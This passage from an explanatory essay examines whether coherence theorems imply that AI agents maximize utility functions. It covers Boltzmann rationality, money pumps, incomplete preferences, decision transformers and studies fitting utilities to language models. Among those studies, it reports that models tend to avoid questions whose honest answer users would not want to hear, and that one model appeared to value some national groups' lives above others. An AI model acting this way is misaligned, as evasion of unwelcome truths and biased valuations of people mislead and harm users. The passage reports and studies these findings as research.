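*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) argues that the soft agent's treatment of coin flips is defensible because chance differs from choice. The agent has to accept the result of a coin flip, but when it makes the choice itself, it could still do something else, and that freedom may be worth having. Pitis therefore thinks Independence should apply to chance but not to the agent's own selection among actions.

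His construction begins with base prospects, which are plans with no randomness of their own, so all the uncertainty comes from the environment. The agent's preferences over lotteries of these prospects satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They are also consistent over time, meaning that the agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action by what it expects to follow. An earlier theorem of Pitis's then provides rewards and discount factors. He also assumes that the agent averages over chance in the same way when the next state offers it a choice, but he leaves the value of that choice open.

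Two more axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and monotonicity, determine that value. IIA has one part for the agent's policy and one for its values. The policy part requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. The value part requires an action's probability to depend only on how much worse off the agent would be without that action. Monotonicity requires that better actions have higher probabilities and that improving one action never lowers the value of the whole set of options.

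Thompson sampling, for instance, violates the policy part. Suppose action *a* is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and action *b* is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. An agent that samples a possible world and takes the best action in it chooses *a* three times as often as *b*. If it can also take an action known to be worth 3, it chooses *a* only twice as often as *b*.

Pitis proves that an agent satisfies all these conditions exactly when it has a soft policy with an entropy bonus, at some temperature. To see why the policy is soft, suppose an advantage of 1 makes an action three times as probable. If three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, the best is three times as probable as the middle one, which is three times as probable as the worst, so an advantage of 2 must make an action nine times as probable. Adding advantages multiplies the probability ratios, so the probability of an action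 must grow exponentially with its advantage.

The bonus takes more work. Let f(p) be the value the agent loses if someone removes an action that it takes with probability p. A set of three actions has to have the same total value whichever order one adds them in, and Pitis shows that this is possible only if

f(p) = −α ln(1 − p)

where α is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, removing one of two equally good actions costs 0.69, and removing one of three costs 0.41. Three actions worth 0 are therefore worth 1.10 together, which is the entropy of an even choice among them. Pitis never assumes that entropy has value. It follows from the value part of IIA, which he calls a strong assumption that does much of the work.

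An agent seems to have little reason to accept that assumption unless it already values choosing. If two actions are equally good, an ordinary maximizer loses nothing when one of them disappears, and the same is true if there are ten. The value part of IIA forbids this, because the agent would lose the same amount, zero, whether the removed action had a probability of one half or one tenth. Pitis acknowledges that his axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable". His motivating example is an agent that, unlike a coin, keeps learning and can adapt its behaviour when the time comes. That gives the agent a reason to want options that might turn out better than expected, which an expected-utility maximizer would also want, but no reason to want a second copy of a button it already understands.

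Pitis himself identifies duplicate actions as the main case in which his axioms shouldn't apply. Suppose a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A soft policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct reply 9%. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions first and then choosing among the groups, but someone must again decide what counts as similar.

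The theorem also needs at least three actions. With only two, as in the choice between the safe action and the risky one, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the policy part of IIA, so the axioms allow functions other than the exponential. The axioms don't determine the temperature for any number of actions. A soft agent's values can also become infinite in a problem that an ordinary maximizer solves easily. In Pitis's example, one action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of everything that follows, while the other gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always taking the first action is worth 20, but at temperatures above about 2.6 the soft agent's equation has no finite solution. A further axiom, that the distant future eventually stops mattering, excludes such cases.

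Even where the axioms are reasonable, they don't remove the need for a utility function. The agent starts with one over base prospects, and the later axioms add a value for choosing. Pitis describes the difference between a soft agent and an ordinary one as a design decision about "whether the agent values its own ability to choose", which is a decision about what the agent should want.

### Money pumps

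A theorem about agents that satisfy the axioms doesn't give an agent a reason to satisfy them. The reason usually given is the threat of a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone better informed isn't a sign of irrationality.

A man with a cup of tea prefers coffee to tea, juice to coffee and tea to juice. A simple way to exploit him is to sell him coffee, then juice, then tea, and charge him each time. If he foresees this, he will stop partway. But Gustafsson describes a series of offers that works even against someone with foresight. The exploiter first offers to go away for a penny. If the man refuses, she offers him juice for his tea, and if he refuses that, she offers him coffee for it. He knows he would accept the coffee, so the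 offer of juice is a choice between juice and coffee, and he would take the juice. His choice at the beginning is therefore between ending up with juice and paying a penny to keep his tea. He prefers tea to juice, so he pays the penny, even though he could have kept the tea for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson uses the same method against the man who broke Independence. Suppose the man holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for $3 million. If he reaches the toss, an exploiter will let him swap it for $1 million. He knows he would swap, so the offer turns his ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He likes that less than the one-in-three chance of $3 million he began with, so he pays the exploiter to withdraw the offer, although he could have refused to swap.

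An agent that always picks the action most likely to succeed satisfies the axioms, so it is safe from such schemes. An agent that samples its actions is vulnerable even if its preferences aren't circular. If someone repeatedly offers it a choice between gambles with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and charges a tiny fee for each switch, it will switch and pay about 37 times in every 100 offers.

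The soft agent is harder to judge because when it gives up 0.5 reward for a duplicate button, the loss of reward is certain but its own score rises from 0 to 0.19. Someone who cares only about the reward will call this exploitation, while someone who accepts Pitis's view that choosing has value will say the agent got something it wanted. The money pump argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because it presupposes an account of what the agent cares about.

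These arguments also assume that an agent chooses at each point by looking only at what can still happen. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can avoid the loss. The tea drinker, for example, loses nothing if he resolves to refuse every offer and does so. Gustafsson rejects this strategy, called resolute choice, as a general defence, but some inference agents are designed to work this way. Tolpin's agent draws one policy and follows it to the end, so it doesn't keep revising its choice the way an agent that samples at every step does.

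### A utility function for any behaviour

The tea drinker might also defend himself by describing his options more finely, saying that he prefers ordinary tea to juice but prefers juice to tea he paid for when he could have kept it. Gustafsson replies that without limits on such descriptions, no sequence of choices could break an axiom. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule blocks the defence, but the axioms then rule out no choices until someone decides which differences it is reasonable to care about.

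The AI researcher Rohin Shah turns the same flexibility into an objection to the whole argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any policy, however strange, he defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns the maximum at every step, so it maximizes this utility function. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximizes the expected value of a utility function over histories, and nobody can exploit it, but it doesn't seem to want anything.

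Utility over histories also has a serious theoretical use. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes a well-known mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner so that it can maximize utilities over its entire history of interaction. In that work, a designer chooses the utility function first, and the behaviour follows from it. Shah's construction starts with the behaviour and derives a utility function from it, so it predicts nothing new.

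His objection is a problem for both sides of the debate about inference. A critic can't win by saying that some utility function fits an inference agent, because one also fits the twitching robot and the agent that kept redefining success. A defender can't say that no utility function fits without specifying the outcomes. The interesting question is whether a utility function over a fairly simple set of outcomes, such as prizes or total reward, fits the agent's choices. Such a function fits the choices of Attias's planner, and it is informative because it predicts what the planner will do from a new starting point.

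Random behaviour limits even Shah's construction. If an agent chooses at random between two actions after the same history, the utility function has to assign 1 to both. Any split between them then maximises utility, so the function is consistent with a 73/27 split but doesn't explain it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah draws the wrong conclusion from this. Coherence concerns how behaviour fits with the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, and these can conflict even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything the agent does. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 and can't use the classes. An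 observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers better memberships and also prefers saving money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has an incentive to change.

Grace describes three ways such incentives might act. The agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the original with fewer internal conflicts, and so to pursue ordinary goals more effectively. It would be unlikely to become something like the twitching robot. She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people still make choices like the millionaire's after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. If an agent has nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it.

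Whether an inference agent has conflicts to remove depends on its targets. A planner with one stored target has no internal conflict, but an agent that conditions on saving money in one situation and on comfort in another may well have the assistant's problem. Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the problem, because each inference is correct given its own event. To notice the waste, the agent needs some way to compare the results of its separate choices, and that comparison is a step towards a single ranking. The soft agent has no internal reason to stop buying duplicate buttons either. Any pressure to stop would come from a designer who counts the lost reward, or from competitors that don't waste theirs.

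Some evidence suggests that coherence can increase as systems become more capable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on using representation theorems to train language models, cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility, though sometimes with unappealing goals. This fits Grace's expectation, but it doesn't show whether any of her three mechanisms was responsible. It also doesn't undermine Shah's main point because, as *Revealed Rationality* puts it, coherence "does not restrict what objective rationalizes behavior".

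### Gaps in the ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that money pumps fail to establish Completeness. He distinguishes indifference from a gap. In both cases the agent has no preference between two options, but with a gap, a small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference. Ngo's architect might have no preference between a cathedral with a magnificent spire and one with magnificent windows. If she were indifferent, slightly better stone for the spire would make her prefer that cathedral. If it doesn't, her preferences have a gap, and no single utility function can represent them, because it would have to give the two cathedrals equal utility, and any improvement to one would then give it higher utility.

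Such gaps allow an agent to make trades that leave it worse off, but they don't force it to. The architect could swap the spire design for the windows, since she doesn't prefer the spire, and then swap the windows for a spire in slightly worse stone, since she doesn't prefer the windows to that either. She would end up with something worse than she started with. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule prevents that loss without ever making her act against a preference.

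The essay *Why Not Subagents* argues that any agent that avoids such losses must maximize a utility function. Thornley replies that the essay considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent vetoes a trade if the new option scores lower than the current one on any of several utility functions. An agent that remembers what it has refused can do better.

Gustafsson has a longer series of offers that is meant to force even a careful agent with gaps in her preferences to pay. It relies on a principle of precaution, under which the architect should avoid continuing if her later choices might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. She therefore pays at the start to escape that risk. A natural response is that the risk comes entirely from her own later choices. She can keep the original design throughout, and if she trusts herself to follow Thornley's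 rule, she has nothing to insure against. Gustafsson would say that a design she has already turned down is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next.

This may be a good principle for judging whether people are rational, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, because an engineer can easily give a program a list of the options it has refused. So Thornley seems right that the pressure towards Completeness is much weaker than the pressure against circular preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) also concludes that insensitivity to small improvements need not be a problem for rational choice, and suggests that it may be a problem only for an agent whose preferences are complete.

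As a side effect of Thornley's rule, each refusal rules out some later choices, so the agent behaves more and more as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. It would have to turn down a great many options before it behaved as if it had filled every gap, and it may never meet that many.

An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore lack an implied utility function over outcomes. But standard inference doesn't produce incomplete preferences. An agent that conditions on one event with one generative model gives every action a probability, so any two actions can be compared by their probabilities. The designer would have to change this setup to make the agent's preferences incomplete.

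An agent could condition on several events separately. Suppose a planner designs houses and wants to stay within budget and please the owner. It chooses one plan over another only if that plan is more likely to achieve each goal. Plan A has an 80% chance of staying within budget and a 40% chance of pleasing the owner, while plan B has chances of 50% and 70%. The planner has no preference between them, and it still has none if A's 80% rises to 82%. It has no single utility function, but each event still works like one, with a value of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The planner has no rule for trading one off against the other. If it conditioned on both events happening together, each plan would have a single probability, and the planner could compare any two plans.

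Gaps can also come from the agent's beliefs. Suppose there is only one success event, but the agent has several predictive models that make conflicting predictions and no way to weigh them. One model gives action A a 40% chance of success and action B 60%, while another gives A 70% and B 50%. The agent may then be unable to rank A and B. This is close to Ngo's description of many partial models that sometimes conflict. Such an agent lacks a single probability for each outcome, but it still has a definite goal, because the success event separates the outcomes it is trying to bring about from the rest.

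## How predictive models conditioned on a goal behave

Coherence theorems give the conditions an agent's choices must meet for a utility function to fit them. Some AI systems choose by prediction alone, with no utility function in their code, so researchers can check whether these systems' choices meet those conditions.

### Continuing a record that ends well

Suppose a neural network has learned to predict the next move from thousands of recorded chess games, each labelled with its result. If an operator labels a new game as a win for White and lets the network choose White's moves, it will tend to play as winners do. The best-known system of this kind is the decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records with numerical rewards. The network learns how probable each action is, given the current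 state and the total reward that followed. An operator then enters a high target reward, and the program takes the actions the network predicts.

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* offered decision transformers as a toy model of Ngo's idea and pointed out that they have neither a utility function nor a reward function. But someone had to score the training records, and the target determines which outcomes count as success. A target of exactly 50 works like a utility of 1 for that score and 0 for every other score, including 60. The same network can therefore behave as if it had a different utility function for each target, without storing any of them. The operator can't necessarily find out from the network how likely the goal is.

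The commenter also warned that these models do not distinguish causation from correlation. Suppose the records come from doctors who could see their patients, while the network has only the charts. The doctors sent home the patients who looked well, and most of those patients recovered. If an operator asks for a recovery, the network will favour sending the patient home, because that usually came before a recovery in the records.

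### Luck mistaken for skill

Decision transformers have trouble with chance even when the records are complete. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. The first always scores 1. The second is a gamble that scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are so large. The third is also a gamble, but it never scores exactly 1. Among the records that end with a score of 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A model with a target of 1 therefore chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could have scored 1 every time with the first. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions.

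In this case, the model would do well if it always took the most probable action. This fails if only a gamble can produce the target score, because the model then gambles every time. Exact conditioning has the same problem, since it also treats lucky outcomes as more likely than they are.

Paster and colleagues prove which targets such a model can reliably reach, assuming unlimited data. For a target to qualify, learning that it was reached must not change the probabilities of what the environment did after any sequence of states and actions. A target score of 1 fails this test because knowing it was reached rules out every losing gamble.

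Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups. It trains the grouping so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help another network predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each episode's score with its group's average and trains the sequence model on these averages. A lucky gamble now scores −2.5, so a target of 1 leads only to the sure action. The table gives each method's best average result on three tasks where the maximum is 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an established method that estimates the value of each action.

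| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER still chooses its actions by prediction, but its targets are expected rewards. This has much the same effect as holding the dynamics fixed in variational inference, and it makes the rewards serve as utilities. A designer who wanted a cautious agent would have to average some other function of the reward.

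### The mountain race

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a failure that remains even when the result of every action is certain. A racer chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, each of which forks once. On the ridge path, one branch leads quickly to the finish and always wins the prize, while the other ends in a chasm. Both branches of the forest path reach the finish more slowly and win the prize with probability 3/4.

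The racer's action prior is even. A model conditioned on winning weights each path by how often it leads to the prize if the later choice is random, which is 1/2 for the ridge and 3/4 for the forest. It therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But the later choice isn't random. At the fork, the model is again conditioned on winning and always takes the right branch, so the ridge would win every time. Overall, the model wins 85% of its races. If it always took the most probable action, it would always choose the forest and win only 75%.

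The agent that undervalued the room with ten buttons made the same mistake. Karwowski and Douglas call it a structural problem, which better predictions won't fix. The model's forecast is correct for a racer who chooses at random, but the model doesn't choose at random. A planner that compared whole routes, as Attias's does, would avoid the mistake, because the best ridge route is better than either forest route.

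No utility function over winning and losing fits the model's first choice. Given how the model will actually behave later, the ridge guarantees a win and the forest gives a 75% chance of one, so anyone who prefers winning should take the ridge. The model's choice is what we would expect from an agent that wants to win but is wrong about what it will do later.

### Measuring incoherence

To measure the mismatch, Karwowski and Douglas compare a policy π with the policy it would follow if it took its own later behaviour into account. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability that everything from here on goes well if the agent takes action *a* and then follows π. The comparison policy is

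π′(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/δ)

where δ controls how strongly the chance of success affects the choice. The incoherence of π is its KL divergence from π′, added up over the steps:

κ = Σ E[KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π′(· | sₜ))]

The average runs over the states that the agent visits when it follows π. A policy is coherent if κ is zero.

In the race, the conditioned model always wins on the ridge and wins 3/4 of the time in the forest. With δ equal to 1, π′ therefore takes the ridge 4/7 (57%) of the time. The model takes it 40% of the time, so its incoherence is 0.059. The two policies are the same at the forks.

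A coherent policy need not be optimal. With δ equal to 1, the coherent racer still takes the forest 43% of the time and wins 89% of its races. Another racer is also perfectly coherent, with a score of zero, but wins only 75% of the time. It would always turn into the chasm if it were on the ridge, so it always takes the forest, where it picks a branch at random. Its first choice is right given what it would do next, and the measure doesn't count the mistake it would make on the ridge because it never goes there. "Coherent" also has a weaker meaning here than in the coherence theorems, where it describes preferences that satisfy axioms such as Independence.

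### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to retrain the model on its own actions. The developer runs the conditioned model, records its wins and losses, trains a new model on them, and conditions the new model on winning. Each round multiplies the probability of each action by that action's current chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

A second repair is to keep the original model and lower the temperature. Dividing the temperature by 2 squares each outcome's probability of success. The forest's probability falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The ridge's average stays at 1/2, because a certain win still has probability 1.

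The third repair folds the posterior into the reward, much as Levine folds in an uneven action prior. Karwowski and Douglas add the logarithm of the conditioned policy to the original reward, condition again from the original prior, and repeat with the latest policy each time. In the race, the reward originally came only at the finish, but folding makes it depend on earlier choices too. The model takes each forest branch half the time, so folding halves that branch's probability of success, from 3/4 to 3/8. The right branch on the ridge keeps its probability of 1, because the model always takes it there. Under the even prior, the ridge's average stays at 1/2, now above the forest's 3/8. But folding also carries over the model's earlier preference for the forest, so at the first choice it still takes the ridge only 47% of the time.

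Karwowski and Douglas prove that all three repairs give the same policies if each action has only one possible result. Conditioning *k* times, with retraining in between, is then equivalent to conditioning once with the temperature divided by *k*. In the race, each repair gives these figures.

| Times conditioned | Probability of taking the ridge | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
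| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |
| 3 | 54% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |

Because of the equivalence, developers can get better behaviour either by retraining the model once or by leaving it unchanged and using more computation each time they run it, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

When chance affects the results, retraining and folding still agree, but lowering the temperature gives different probabilities. This is because lowering the temperature changes the agent's definition of success, while retraining makes the agent better at pursuing the original one. The difference is tiny in the example that Karwowski and Douglas use, where one action has a probability of 41.0% after two rounds of retraining and 41.2% after halving the temperature. It can be much larger. In the earlier choice between the safe action and the risky one, conditioning once at a temperature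 of 2 gives the safe action a probability of 52%. A second round of retraining raises this to 54%, and further rounds bring it towards 100%. Halving the temperature instead lowers it from 52% to 48%, and further cooling brings it towards zero.

Karwowski and Douglas also state that retraining never lowers the expected sum of rewards, but they prove only that it never lowers the probability of success. When outcomes depend on chance, the expected reward can still fall, as it did with the safe and risky actions at a temperature of 1. If each action's result is certain, both quantities rise. If the original prior gives every action some probability, repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy, where "optimal" has to mean most likely to succeed.

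Retraining brings a model closer to maximizing an implied utility, which is the probability of success that its likelihood gives each outcome. This supports the critics who say that a well-functioning inference agent behaves like a utility maximizer. It also supports a narrower claim by the defenders, because retraining needs only records and a success label, and the finished network needn't contain a utility function.

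Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on toy problems, but they see a link to ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the action that is best if later choices are random is also best if they are optimal. In those cases the mistake in the mountain race does no harm, and Karwowski and Douglas suggest that these algorithms approximate simple conditioning. Another commenter on *On Goal-Models* explained this more simply, saying that most of these algorithms begin by exploring at random, so their first estimates describe a random player.

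### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models also start out as predictors. They learn to continue text, and they condition on a prompt. Developers then usually fine-tune them with reinforcement learning on their own outputs. This resembles the retraining repair, though how closely is an open question. The finished model has no utility function in its code, so researchers have tested whether one fits its choices.

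In one sense, a language model's choices always fit a utility function. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit, then picks a token by a soft policy that treats the logits as values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly the random utility model from economics, with the logits as utilities. But these utilities belong to labels such as "A" and "B" in a particular prompt. Whether the model has preferences about what the labels stand for depends on whether the scores stay consistent across prompts.

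Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on a large scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, sampled several answers and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome *x* a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², so that

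P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To test the fit, they used it to predict choices that they had held back.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle like the tea drinker's, while an agent that answered at random would produce cycles in 25%. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

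Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) addressed the worry that answers about kayaks and asteroids have no consequences for the model. In the study, 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among them. Nearly all the models shared some preferences, such as avoiding questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

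### When the wording changes

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and with the questions placed in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. But utilities over hundreds of outcomes can be highly correlated even when many outcomes of similar value switch order.

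The order of the options had a larger effect. When a model had no clear favourite, it often chose the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. This interpretation is plausible, but the fitted utility then describes an average over prompts, and in any one prompt the position of an option can decide the choice. Wang and colleagues also found large position effects in several models and removed them statistically.

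In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned the finding about human lives. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. A forced choice can make a negligible leaning look firm. It is also possible that developers trained the model to give the neutral answer, and that a slight leaning appears only when that answer isn't available. Neither format is a better measure of the real preference, though an agent that had to allocate rescue teams might face something closer to the forced choice.

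Other studies have found similar instability. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, and all were averse to risk. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some of 30 models choosing between earlier and later rewards changed their choices by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models gave numerical judgments that didn't fit a single utility in dollars, and the offer they favoured sometimes depended on the type of question.

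Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote a ladder of seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model's preferences are consistent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same rival. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladders' results met this standard, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they favoured the better one 97% of the time.

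The standard is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, and most of the results did rise overall. A simple fitted model also predicted held-back choices well, but Ajayi and colleagues argue that a utility function can predict most choices and still miss many contradictions among them. Unlike Mazeika's group, they found no clear improvement with model size. One likely reason is that random triples usually contain outcomes of very different value, which are easy to rank consistently, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value. Letting a model reason before answering often helped, and raised the smallest version of GPT-5.4 from 25% to 58%.

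We would expect some instability from a model that conditions on text. Changing a decision transformer's target changes its implied utility function, and rewording a prompt may have a similar, though usually smaller, effect on a language model.

### What a good fit can show

A fitted utility function is informative if it predicts choices that researchers didn't use to fit it. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot can't do this because it only restates what the robot does. Mazeika's fit uses two numbers for each of 500 outcomes to describe choices among nearly 125,000 possible pairs. The fit is therefore evidence of an approximate implied utility function, but only for choices between described outcomes in similar prompts.

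Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such a utility also governs other behaviour. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

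The entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since entries won 76.8% when the prompt urged the writer to make an effort. What the sponsor would fund also affected the writing, which got worse when the cause was harmful. An agent that maximized the fitted utility and believed the offer would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. So the utility that fits these models' choices doesn't seem to explain how well they write.

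Even a perfect fit couldn't show that a model has an explicit utility function, because the researchers compute the utilities and the model may produce the same choices in some other way. Mazeika and colleagues found more direct evidence by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activity therefore contains enough information to work out the ranking, but the model may not use that information when it chooses. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the activity used by the probes and checking whether the model's choices change as the altered utilities predict.
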